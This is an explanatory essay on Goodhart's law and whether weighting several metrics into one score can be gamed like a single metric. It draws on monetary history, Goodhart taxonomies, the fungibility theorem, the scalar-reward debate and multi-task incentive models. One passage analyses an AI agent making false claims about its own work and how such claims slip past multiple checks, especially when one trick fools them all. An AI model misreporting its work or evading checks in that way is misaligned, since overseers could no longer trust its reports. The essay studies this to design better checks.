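# Whether combining many metrics into one score recreates the Goodhart problem of a single metric

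## What is Goodhart's law, and what is the objection to combining metrics?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people pursue it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The entry *Goodhart's Law* on the online forum LessWrong illustrates it with the story of a Soviet factory whose managers were judged by the number of shoes it produced. The factory soon made larger numbers of tiny, useless shoes.

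The *true goal* is what the designer of a measurement system wants but cannot measure directly. A *metric*, or *proxy*, is a measurable stand-in for all or part of the true goal. *Gaming* means raising a metric, intentionally or not, in ways that do not serve the true goal. The *optimiser* is the person, organisation or system that picks the option with the best measured result, such as a factory manager, a school, a company or a machine-learning system in training.

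A common remedy is to use several metrics. A factory judged on both the number of its shoes and their total weight cannot succeed by making only tiny shoes. The objection is that an optimiser must somehow trade the metrics off against each other, which amounts to combining them into a single total, and that this total can be gamed like any other metric.

### Origin in monetary policy

In the early 1970s many central banks began setting targets for the stock of money to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets, according to Goodhart's first-person account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

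Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, where economists followed a narrow measure of money called M1 (roughly cash and current accounts) and a broad one called M3, which also counted savings and other time deposits. They had fitted equations that predicted both from incomes, prices and interest rates, and in 1972 one of the economists judged such equations accurate enough to guide policy. By then, a 1971 reform had ended the ceilings on bank lending and the agreement by which the big banks fixed their interest rates. Hacche tested the old equations on the ten quarters that followed in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of them, and the error was statistically significant in eight. Only two of the errors for M1 were significant.

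Hacche's explanation was that banks had started to compete for large deposits. According to Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, this competition led banks to narrow the gap between the interest they charged on loans and the interest they paid on deposits, and at times the gap turned negative. When it did, a company could borrow money, deposit it and keep the difference. Officials called this the "merry-go-round". It increased M3 without anyone buying anything, and Goodhart still holds that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy. This was gaming in the sense defined above, even though no company was trying to raise M3.

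Anyone who compared M3 with a second measure, M1, had a warning that M3 alone could not provide, because M1 stayed close to its forecasts and M3 did not. Goodhart had urged the Bank in February 1971 to concentrate on M1 because he expected the reform to distort M3. Nobody tried M1 as the main target, so we don't know whether it would have stayed reliable in that role.

A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies Goodhart's paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney as the first to contain the law. Goodhart originally wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called the law a throwaway line in a speech and said he is better known for it than for his more serious academic articles.

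### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's original remark does not explain why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which Garrabrant first set out in the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In their model, every possible state of the world has a true value G and a metric value M. A regulator who cannot see G permits only states in which M reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold puts more pressure on the metric.

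*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the states with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a large positive error. Suppose that G and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. A state with an M of 10 then has an average G of only 5. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is much shorter. Every inexact metric has this defect, but it is the mildest of the four because the option with the highest M still has the highest expected G.

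That is no longer true in *extremal* Goodhart, where optimizing the metric heavily leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the original pattern. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a metric that does not cause the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example that students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, this relationship will probably disappear.

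In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to the metric, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind the original law. The merry-go-round fits this description because the companies' pursuit of profit spoiled M3 as a measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the law does not seem to have been about the regressional kind.

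Averaging several metrics partly cancels their independent errors. In the bell-curve case above, if two equally noisy metrics average 10, the expected G is about 6.7, compared with 5 for a single metric at 10. An adversary's tricks don't necessarily cancel, because the same person can look for weaknesses in every metric.

### The case for several metrics

Manheim's paper is a catalogue of ways to make metrics harder to game. Five of its strategies belong to the design process:

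- check that the goals are coherent;
- settle conflicts between goals by structured discussion and compromise;
- work out how the metric is causally related to the goal;
- imagine in advance how people will game it ("pre-gaming");
- monitor behaviour afterwards.

Six more are features of the metrics themselves:

- diversification, which means using several metrics;
- secrecy;
- choosing the metric or its weights only after people have acted;
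- randomisation;
- "soft" metrics such as the judgement of peers;
- limits, which ask for an adequate result instead of the highest possible one.

The last strategy is to abandon measurement where it does more harm than good.

Manheim's main argument for diversification is that different metrics usually call for different behaviour, so somebody who games one is likely to lose ground on another. Adding metrics can also protect work that would otherwise go unmeasured. If a school is measured only on reading and arithmetic, it has a reason to cut science, art and physical education. Adding even a crude measure, such as the hours spent in art classes, weakens that reason. Several metrics can also predict better than one. A weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience is a better guide to basketball ability than height alone, although Manheim considers it only a partial solution unless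 somebody also understands what causes the ability.

Using several metrics makes the target more complicated, so it is harder for people to work towards and harder for the designer to see how they might game it. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, a revised version of the paper, Manheim (2023) warns that extra metrics are of little use if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, adding exams in more subjects does not help against students who cheat in exams. Manheim also distinguishes diversification from aggregation, which merges several metrics into one number, and a designer can diversify without aggregating.

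*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a more recent, mathematical argument. It considers an AI agent that reports on its own work to the person it works for, who runs several checks on each report. If each of K checks independently catches a false claim with probability s, all of them miss it with probability (1 − s)^K. If the agent never gains from a false claim that a check has caught, this is also the largest share of claims that can be false and still benefit the agent. With three checks that each catch half of all false claims, the limit is one in eight, and with six it is one in 64.

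The result depends heavily on the checks being independent, and they aren't independent when one trick works on all of them. It also depends on rejecting any claim that fails a single check. A weighted sum doesn't do this, because good results on two checks can outweigh a bad result on the third. So the bound is a good argument for having several checks, but not much of an argument for adding up their results.

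### The objection as two claims

The newsletter post *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* objects that if an engineer combines two metrics, X and Y, as 0.7X + 0.3Y, "that too is a metric subject to Goodhart". Manheim and Garrabrant lean toward the same view. Their analysis assumes a single metric, but a footnote adds that the use of multiple metrics follows "similar dynamics". They do not argue for this, and "similar" leaves it open whether several metrics fail as soon or as badly as one. By the end of the same year, Manheim was recommending diversification.

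The objection makes two separate claims:

1. An optimiser of several metrics acts as if it maximised one weighted sum, that is, the total obtained by multiplying each metric by a fixed weight and adding the results.
2. An optimiser can game this sum as easily as it can game a single metric.

The claim about weighted sums is based on the idea that anyone choosing between options must decide how much of one metric is worth giving up for a gain in another, and that a fixed rate of exchange between metrics is a set of weights. A mathematical theorem supports this for some sets of options but not others.

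The claim about gaming does not follow from the claim about weighted sums. An employer who bases bonuses on a published weighted sum makes the claim about weighted sums true, but staff may still find the sum harder to game than any one of its parts. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a related case, in which people manipulate the inputs of a statistical prediction formula at a cost that the designer knows. For some kinds of cost, the designer can make the prediction manipulation-proof by evaluating each candidate set of coefficients under the manipulation it would provoke. Designers seldom know those costs so well, but the result shows that a formula with several weighted inputs need not be as exposed as the objection supposes. Avoiding weighted sums does not guarantee safety either. A rule that rejects a claim if it fails any one check is not a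 weighted sum, but it still accepts a lie that passes every check.

### A worked example

We can test both claims with a small numerical example. Suppose a school can spend the year in one of three ways. Metric 1 is its reading score and metric 2 is its arithmetic score. The true value is what the year is worth to the pupils, which the designer of the metrics cannot observe.

| Option | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | True value |
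|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Push on metric 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Push on metric 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The optimiser's *menu* is the set of options open to it at a given time. If it is scored on metric 1 alone, it picks the push on metric 1 from this menu, because that option scores 10 points and the others score 7 and 2. If it is scored on metric 2 alone, it picks the push on metric 2. Either choice has a true value of 2, although an option with a true value of 7 was available.

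A *composite score* is any single number computed from several metrics, and a weighted sum is the most familiar kind. Let w be the share of the weight on metric 1, so that metric 2 has the remaining 1 − w. The three options then score as follows:

- balanced work: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7
- push on metric 1: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- push on metric 2: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

The weighted sum selects balanced work only when metric 1's weight, w, is between 0.375 and 0.625. Above that range it selects the push on metric 1, and below it the push on metric 2. At either end of the range, balanced work ties with the corresponding push.

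With equal weights the scores are 7, 6 and 6, and the sum works even though each metric fails by itself. With the newsletter's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the push on metric 1 scores higher, at 7.6 to 7, and the school does no better than if reading had been the only metric. Equal weights work here partly because the table is symmetrical, which a designer who cannot see the last column cannot check.

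The limits of the range come from *compensation*, which means making up for a low result on one metric with a high result on another. Compared with balanced work, the push on metric 1 gains three points on metric 1 and loses five on metric 2. The gain outweighs the loss when metric 1 has more than 62.5% of the weight, because a point of metric 1 then counts for more than five thirds of a point of metric 2.

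Some comparisons need no weights. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. If the school could also choose half-hearted work with scores of 6 and 5, balanced work would dominate it. None of the three options in the table dominates another, since each push is best on one metric and balanced work beats it on the other. The options that no other option on the menu dominates form the menu's *Pareto set*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here the Pareto set is the whole menu. It includes both pushes because domination depends only on the metrics, not on the true value.

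## Does anything that optimises several metrics maximise a weighted sum of them?

Something that optimises several metrics doesn't always maximise a weighted sum of them. If the optimiser can mix its options, for example by tossing a coin to choose between them, then every undominated option maximises some weighted sum. Without mixing, it can choose an undominated option that doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Even with mixing, the weights may differ from one set of options to another, so its choices across many sets may not all maximise the same weighted sum.

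### The fungibility theorem

The theorem about mixing comes from Stuart Armstrong's *If you don't know the name of the game*, a LessWrong post about bargaining between two people. Another contributor, Nisan, restated it for any finite number of values in *A fungibility theorem*. Things are fungible if one can replace another, and the theorem gives a rate at which each value can be traded for the others. Nisan had in mind values such as one's own welfare and the welfare of all mammals, but the mathematics applies to any scores that depend on what the optimiser does, including metrics.

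The theorem's one condition is that the menu of options must be *convex*. This means that for any two options p and q, and any probability t, the menu also contains an option whose score on every metric is t times p's score plus (1 − t) times q's. An optimiser that can choose between options by tossing a coin, biased if necessary, meets this condition as long as a gamble's score on each metric is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible results, and the toss itself doesn't affect the score. Someone who thinks it fairer to toss a coin for the last sweet than to hand it to either child has a value that breaks this requirement.

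By the theorem, if the menu meets the condition and p is undominated, the metrics m₁, …, mₙ can be given weights c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and at least one positive, such that no option on the menu has a higher total c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ than p. At least one weight has to be positive because every option maximises a sum whose weights are all zero.

Conversely, if all the weights are positive, any option that maximises the sum is undominated, because an option that dominated it would have a higher total.

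### Where the weights come from

With two metrics, the proof is a matter of drawing a line:

1. Plot each option as a point, with metric 1 on the horizontal axis and metric 2 on the vertical axis. Because the optimiser can mix options, the points form a shape without dents or holes: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
2. Take an undominated option p and shade the quarter of the plane above and to the right of it. An option in the shaded area would beat p on both metrics, so the area contains no options.
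3. The shape and the shaded area are both convex and do not overlap. A standard result in geometry, the hyperplane separation theorem, guarantees that a straight line can separate them. Since both reach p, the line goes through p.
4. Write the line as c₁x + c₂y = k, with the signs chosen so that c₁x + c₂y is at least k everywhere in the shaded area. That area extends forever to the right, so c₁ cannot be negative, or points far enough to the right would fall below k. The area also extends forever upwards, so c₂ cannot be negative either.
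5. Every option on the menu lies on the other side of the line or on it, where the sum is at most k. Option p scores exactly k, so it maximises the sum.

With three metrics the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* gives the general argument. It also notes that the list of metrics must be finite and that the theorem does not guarantee that a menu has an undominated option. A menu does have one if the set of achievable scores is bounded and includes its own edges.

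The slope of the line is the rate of exchange between the metrics. Suppose the school can mix its three original options, balanced work at (7, 7) and the two pushes at (10, 2) and (2, 10). The achievable scores then form a triangle, and the undominated ones lie on the two edges that meet at (7, 7). The whole triangle lies on one side of a line through that corner only if the line's slope is between −5/3 and −3/5, the slopes of the two edges. A weight of w on metric 1 gives a slope of −w/(1 − w), so w must be between 0.375 and 0.625, as before.

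Fewer weights work for an option on an edge. A fair coin toss between balanced work and the push on metric 1 has average scores of 8.5 and 4.5, and no option dominates it. It maximises a weighted sum only when w is exactly 0.625, but balanced work, the push and the toss then all score 7, so an optimiser maximising that sum would have no reason to prefer the toss. The theorem guarantees that an undominated option is among the best for some weights, but it may tie with others, and Armstrong adds a rule for breaking such ties.

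### Related theorems

The same proof appears in several fields, with other quantities in place of the metrics. In the *complete class theorem*, from statistics, these quantities are a decision rule's results in each possible state of the world. Each undominated rule is then the best one for some assignment of probabilities to those states, and the probabilities are the weights. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) explains the theorem this way and uses it to argue for reasoning with probabilities.

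Demski originally stated that all the weights would be positive, but accepted a correction from Jessica Taylor, who gave a counterexample in a comment. Somebody forecasts the probability that a coin will land heads, and the penalty is the square of the error. Forecasting zero is undominated, because no other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails. But it is the best forecast only if heads has zero weight. In the geometrical proof, this happens when the separating line is parallel to one of the axes.

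In a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, the metrics are the welfare of different people. The theorem assumes that each person's welfare and the overall moral evaluation both follow the standard axioms of expected utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that *ex-ante Pareto* connects the two by requiring that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. It follows that the overall evaluation is a weighted sum of individual welfare. Nisan's version needs less, because it doesn't assume that there is an overall evaluation to maximise.

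Harsanyi's weights stay fixed only if everyone agrees on the probabilities, as Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters*. In Critch's framework, as Demski describes it, people whose predictions come true gain weight and the others lose it.

### Options that cannot be mixed

The theorem can fail when the optimiser has to pick one option outright. Suppose that balanced work gives the school lower scores than before, and is worth less to the pupils, while the pushes stay the same:

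| Option | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Push on metric 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Push on metric 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Balanced work is still undominated, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. The pushes still score 2 + 8w and 10 − 8w. These average 6 for every w, so at least one push scores 6 or more, while balanced work now scores 5.

On the graph, balanced work now lies below the line joining the two pushes, so at least one push lies above any line drawn through it. Balanced work would need to score at least 6 on both metrics for any weights to select it, and at exactly 6 it would only tie.

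A school can still choose balanced work if it picks the option whose lower score is highest, since that score is 5 for balanced work and 2 for either push. This school uses both metrics and never picks a dominated option from this menu, yet it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of them. So not every optimiser of several metrics maximises a weighted sum. This also matters for the true goal, because balanced work is the only option worth more than 2, and the weighted sums miss it.

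If the school tosses a fair coin to choose between the two pushes, it scores 6 on each metric on average, which dominates balanced work at (5, 5). A biased coin also works if the chance of the push on metric 1 is between 37.5% and 62.5%. If the designer looks only at averages, the school can skip the coin and push on reading in half its classes and on arithmetic in the other half. Mixing makes the set of achievable average scores convex, so the theorem applies again.

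The toss is worse for the pupils, because both of its results have a true value of 2, compared with 5 for balanced work. Mixing restores the theorem only by adding an option that looks better on the metrics and is worse for the true goal. Demski uses a similar menu, with options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds, to argue that a sensible agent should give up (2, 2) for a mixture of the other two. That is good advice if the numbers measure what the agent wants, but it can be bad advice if they are proxies.

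A commenter on Nisan's post made the same point with food and water. Suppose how long somebody survives depends on both, but far more on the scarcer one than on the total. In the commenter's formula, somebody with 100 units of each survives just over 100 days, and somebody with 1,000 units of one and none of the other survives one day. A coin toss between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water gives an average of 500 units of each, which dominates 100 of each, but the person who takes it survives only one day whichever way the coin lands.

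A commenter in the thread pointed out that the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Nisan assumes that the chooser wants the highest expected amount of each value whenever the others stay the same. Somebody with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food for certain than a 50% chance of seven, so food is not a value in this sense. Designers of metrics still have a problem, because reading and arithmetic scores may well complement each other as food and water do, and an optimiser rewarded for their averages will still mix efforts to raise one with efforts to raise the other.

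It is also debatable whether an optimiser should insist on undominated options. Another commenter compared three outcomes on ten values. Outcome A scores 100 on one value and zero on the other nine. B scores 99.99 on the first value and 50 on each of the others, and C scores 99.98 on the first and 45 on each of the others. B dominates C, and nothing dominates A, but most people would prefer C to A. A decision procedure that cannot always find B might do better by usually choosing C than by always choosing an undominated option that is often A. The theorem does not apply to such a procedure, because it covers only undominated choices.

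### Weights for each menu, or for every menu

If mixing is possible and the optimiser never picks a dominated option, its choice on each menu maximises some weighted sum of the metrics. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai replied that this does not make the optimiser equivalent to a weighted sum, because it may need different weights on different menus. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist for each menu, not that the same weights work for all of them.

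Wei Dai's example was *Nash bargaining*, a rule that picks the option with the highest product of two parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. For the school, each metric can represent one party's payoff, with a payoff of zero if there is no agreement, so the rule maximises metric 1 times metric 2.

Suppose that in an ordinary year the school can only mix the two pushes, which score (10, 2) and (2, 10). The metrics add up to 12 in every mixture, and their product is highest at (6, 6). This point maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. In another year, a new reading scheme improves the push on metric 1 to (18, 2). The product is now highest at (11, 5.5), which maximises a weighted sum only if a point of metric 2 counts twice as much as a point of metric 1 (w = 1/3). With equal weights, the school would choose (18, 2) instead, so no fixed weights fit both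 years.

The objection to combining metrics needs the stronger statement, because if the weights depend on the menu, there is no single total that the optimiser always pursues. Calculating the weights may also be pointless. Wei Dai described someone working out the Nash solution, turning the slope at that point into weights, and programming a machine to maximise the weighted sum. The machine would then find the answer its programmer already had. Taylor similarly criticised Demski's post, arguing that the weights rationalise a Nash bargain after the fact but don't describe how it came about.

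Nisan responded by treating all the menus as one. Suppose the optimiser has a *prior* over menus (a probability for each menu it might face) and must choose its rule before it knows which menu will come up. Each rule then has an expected score on each metric, and the rules form a single large menu. The theorem applies to this menu too, so any undominated rule maximises one weighted sum of expected scores, with the same weights for every menu.

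If the two kinds of year in the example are equally likely, the Nash rule turns out to be dominated:

| Rule | Ordinary year | Year with the new scheme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | (6, 6) | (11, 5.5) | (8.5, 5.75) |
| Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | (2, 10) | (18, 2) | (10, 6) |

The fixed weights produce better results on both metrics because they concentrate effort on arithmetic in ordinary years and on reading when reading points are easier to gain. Any weight on metric 1 between a third and a half leads to the same choices. But if every push is still worth only 2 to the pupils, they gain nothing from the improvement in the metrics.

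Armstrong originally proved the theorem in this setting. In his example, two people will divide a few euros, and one of them will also be offered a chance of an aircraft carrier. Each is equally likely to get the offer. Another well-known bargaining rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, would give whoever gets the offer a 50% chance of the ship and the other person a 50% chance of €3. Before they know who will get the offer, each person therefore has a 25% chance of the ship. If they agree beforehand that whoever gets the offer takes the ship, each has a 50% chance. Armstrong shows that an agreement is undominated, judged beforehand, only if it uses the same rate of exchange between the two people's interests in every possible game. If it used a different rate in one game, changing the choice there would raise the overall total.

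This argument works only for somebody who knows the odds, can commit to a rule in advance and can do the calculations. Armstrong also requires separate games to be independent. Two games for the left and right shoes of a pair are not independent, because winning one shoe changes the value of the other. Wei Dai added that a different prior would lead to different weights, so a general procedure such as Nash bargaining still does not match any single weighted sum.

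A commenter called Perplexed doubted that the commitment was reasonable. Once people learn which game they are playing, they may have good reason to strike a new bargain, and someone still bound by the old one may have nothing left to gain from it. Armstrong replied that each change in the exchange rate worsens the expected results. But he conceded that the parties must first bargain over the rate, and that the theorem does not determine the outcome.

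Whether fixed weights describe an optimiser depends on how it makes its choices. A school has a reason to use the same weights every year if it plans for its average results over many years and knows roughly what options it will have, but not if it considers each year's options separately.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers disagree about a similar question in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, known as a *scalar* reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They acknowledged that a system may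 have several objectives, but wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley disagree. They recall that when they presented their work on multiple objectives in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their main objection to weighted sums is that in some environments no weights lead the system to certain *policies* (ways of behaving), one of which may be the best compromise. Even where suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find. In their experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning a system to behave safely sometimes took much more time and effort with a single reward than with several.

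The fungibility theorem limits the first of these objections. If a system can choose between policies at random, and only its average results matter, then every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum. So if a policy maximises no weighted sum, like balanced work at (5, 5), either the system cannot mix policies or some mixture beats that policy on average. In the second case, the objection holds only if average results are the wrong measure.

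*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring a policy that has several objectives. The first averages the results on each objective and then computes a score from those averages. This suits a commuter who wants a short journey on average over many months. The second scores each result separately and then averages the scores, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. The two methods always agree for weighted sums, but they can differ for other scores.

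Suppose the school's score is the lower of its two metrics. The coin toss between the pushes averages 6 on both metrics, so the first method scores it 6, above balanced work at 5. But each push has a lower metric of 2, so the second method scores the toss 2, and balanced work wins. An optimiser that uses the second method maximises the expected value of a single number, but that number isn't a weighted sum of the metrics, and the optimiser chooses balanced work even though the toss has a higher average on both. The claim that a scalar reward is enough is therefore weaker than the claim that a weighted sum is enough.

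Vamplew and his co-authors accept that a score other than a weighted sum can avoid the problem of missing policies, but they argue that it creates other problems if the system receives only the final number. If the aim is to reach a threshold on one objective and then maximise another, nobody can compute the score until the task ends, because a later loss may take the system back below the threshold. The system therefore gets no feedback during the task, which slows its learning. It also needs a record of its results so far in order to choose well. If people's priorities change, it has to learn a new policy, whereas a system that receives the objectives separately can prepare policies for different priorities in advance.

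The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a single reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, reply that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, whereas turning a list into one number loses information. This is a good argument for giving a system its separate results, but it doesn't show that the system can choose between options without some overall ranking. Their proposal gives the system a function that turns the list into one number when it has to decide.

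*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no reward can express if it depends only on the current situation and not on what happened earlier. It also gives efficient methods for checking whether a task has a suitable reward of this kind and constructing one if it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what must be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting the hypothesis itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a scalar reward cannot express a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable or treats some considerations as having no common measure.

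Rodriguez-Soto adds that some preferences, such as a strict order of priority among objectives, cannot be represented by a numerical score, and that some scores have no best policy. An example of a score with no best policy is one that equals the school's average on metric 1 while that average is below 10, and zero if it reaches 10. If the school can choose at random between balanced work and the push on metric 1, it can always raise its score by making the push a little more likely, but its score falls to zero if it makes the push certain.

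## Is a weighted sum as easy to game as one metric?

A weighted sum is usually harder to game than a single metric, but how much harder depends on whether the same trick works on every metric in it. If one trick raises them all, adding metrics helps only a little. But a trick that raises one metric and lowers another may not raise the sum at all, even when each metric is easy to game by itself. To test this, we assume from here on that the optimiser maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights.

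### Effort follows the score

Economists study this question with *multi-task models*, in which a person divides effort between several activities and is paid according to what can be measured. The best-known comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect a bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they can teach what is on the test. A bonus changes what people work on as well as how hard they work. It can also reward effort that teaches nothing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils test answers to improve her own rating.

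In 1994, Feltham and Xie analysed a version of the model in which every effect is proportional to effort. Suppose a school can put effort into teaching reading, teaching arithmetic, and the trick of persuading weak pupils to stay at home on the day of the reading test. For the goal and for each metric, three numbers show how much one unit of each activity adds. The true goal is (1, 1, 0), because both kinds of teaching help pupils and the trick does not. Metric 1, the average reading score of those who sit the test, is (1, 0, 1), because teaching reading and the trick both raise it.

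The calculation then has five steps:

1. Efforts of a₁, a₂ and a₃ cost the school ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²), so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last.
2. The school gets a bonus of b for each point of its score. If one unit of an activity adds y points, the school does more of it until the cost of a little more equals the bonus for it, which happens at an effort of b × y.
3. The three efforts are therefore b times the score's own list (y₁, y₂, y₃). A bigger bonus buys more effort, but in the same proportions.
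4. Call the true value minus the cost of effort the *surplus*. Write d for the true goal's list, and d·y for the result of multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding up. The surplus is b(d·y) − ½b²(y·y). The best bonus is (d·y)/(y·y), which gives a surplus of (d·y)²/(2y·y).
5. If the designer could reward the true goal directly, the efforts would equal d and the surplus would be ½(d·d). The score therefore achieves a share of (d·y)² / ((d·d)(y·y)) of the best possible surplus.

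This share is the squared cosine of the angle between d and y, drawn as arrows. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used the cosine to measure the distortion of a performance measure. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it so that it would equal the share of the surplus. The share is 1 if the score rewards activities in the same proportions as the true goal, and 0 if the arrows are at right angles.

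For the reading score alone, d·y is 1, while d·d and y·y are both 2, so the share is a quarter. The best bonus is half a point of value per point scored. The school then puts half a unit of effort each into teaching reading and the trick, and none into arithmetic. If the designer overlooked the trick and set the bonus at 1, the surplus would be zero, because one unit of reading would be worth 1 and the school's efforts would cost 1.

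In practice, effort seems to follow the score. To improve teaching, the University of Rochester's business school changed how it evaluated and rewarded its staff in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly and research output fell, according to a study cited in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007).

### Adding a second metric

Now suppose the designer adds an arithmetic score. There are three ways to collect it, and the trick affects each differently:

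- The arithmetic test is on the same day as the reading test, and the score is again the average of those who attend. Keeping weak pupils away raises both metrics, so the new metric is (0, 1, 1).
- The arithmetic test is on another day. The trick has no effect on it, so the metric is (0, 1, 0).
- The test is on the same day, but absent pupils count as zero. The trick now lowers the arithmetic score, and the metric is (0, 1, −1).

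Each row of the table shows the share of the best possible surplus that the designer can achieve:

| Second metric | Effect of the trick on it | Equal weights | Best weights | Best weights, cheap trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| (0, 1, 1) | Raises it | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| (0, 1, 0) | None | 67% | 75% | 60% |
| (0, 1, −1) | Lowers it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the trick raises both metrics, their sum is (1, 1, 2). The school now has a reason to teach arithmetic, but the sum rewards the trick twice as much as either kind of teaching. The improvement from 25% to 33% also depends on the designer cutting the bonus to a third of a point. With a bonus of 1 on each metric, the surplus is −1, compared with zero for the reading score alone at that rate.

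When the trick does not affect arithmetic, the sum is (1, 1, 1), and the designer can improve it by giving arithmetic twice the weight of reading. Part of the gain comes from arithmetic being the better metric, since it achieves 50% by itself. If reading has more than two thirds of the weight, the sum does worse than arithmetic alone. A sum with the best weights can never do worse than its best metric, because the designer could put all the weight on that metric.

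The metric that counts absent pupils as zero achieves 25%, the same as the reading score by itself, because the school would waste effort on getting every pupil to attend on test day. But the two metrics add up to (1, 1, 0), which is exactly the true goal, so the school loses in arithmetic whatever it gains in reading by keeping pupils at home.

In the last column, the trick is a quarter as demanding as teaching. The simple angle rule no longer applies, because it assumes that all activities are equally demanding and that doing one doesn't make another harder or easier. Budde shows that in other cases the angle to measure is between the efforts the score produces and the best possible efforts. An easy trick does the most damage when it raises every metric, and the second metric then hardly helps.

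The contrast grows with the number of metrics. Suppose a school teaches ten equally valuable subjects and tests each of them. If a trick as well as teaching can raise one subject's score, a bonus for that score alone achieves 5% of the possible surplus. A bonus for an equally weighted sum of all ten scores achieves 91% if the trick works on only one test, but 9% if it works on all of them. So in this model a sum is not as easy to game as one metric, though it nearly is when the metrics share an easy trick.

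### When metrics can remove the distortion

*Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) shows that a designer with as many metrics as activities can produce the best proportions of effort if the metrics are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. The school whose trick raises both test scores could add attendance on test day as a third metric. The trick lowers attendance, so attendance's list is (0, 0, −1). With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the three metrics add up to (1, 1, 0), so the trick no longer raises the combined score. A designer doesn't always need this many metrics. The reading score and an arithmetic score that counts absentees as zero achieved the same result with two.

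*Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) gives a related condition. The balanced scorecard is a management system that tracks financial and non-financial measures together. Its inventors, Kaplan and Norton, feared that paying managers by a weighted sum of these measures would reward those who did well on a few and neglected the rest. Budde calls a set of metrics *balanced* if no change of effort can alter one metric without altering another metric or the true goal. In the model, if a balanced set has no redundant metrics, some weighted sum of it produces the best possible efforts, so Kaplan and Norton's fear is unfounded. The result requires excluding redundant metrics because two copies of the same bad metric would also count as balanced.

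To apply these results, the designer must know how every activity affects every metric and the true goal, or she cannot calculate the weights. She must also count every trick as an activity, including those nobody has thought of yet, and each new one may require another metric. Finally, she must be able to use all the metrics she needs. Budde points out that a court can check a firm's accounts more easily than its customer surveys, so a contract may have to leave some measures out. If the set is balanced and has no redundant metric, leaving out even one makes the best result unattainable.

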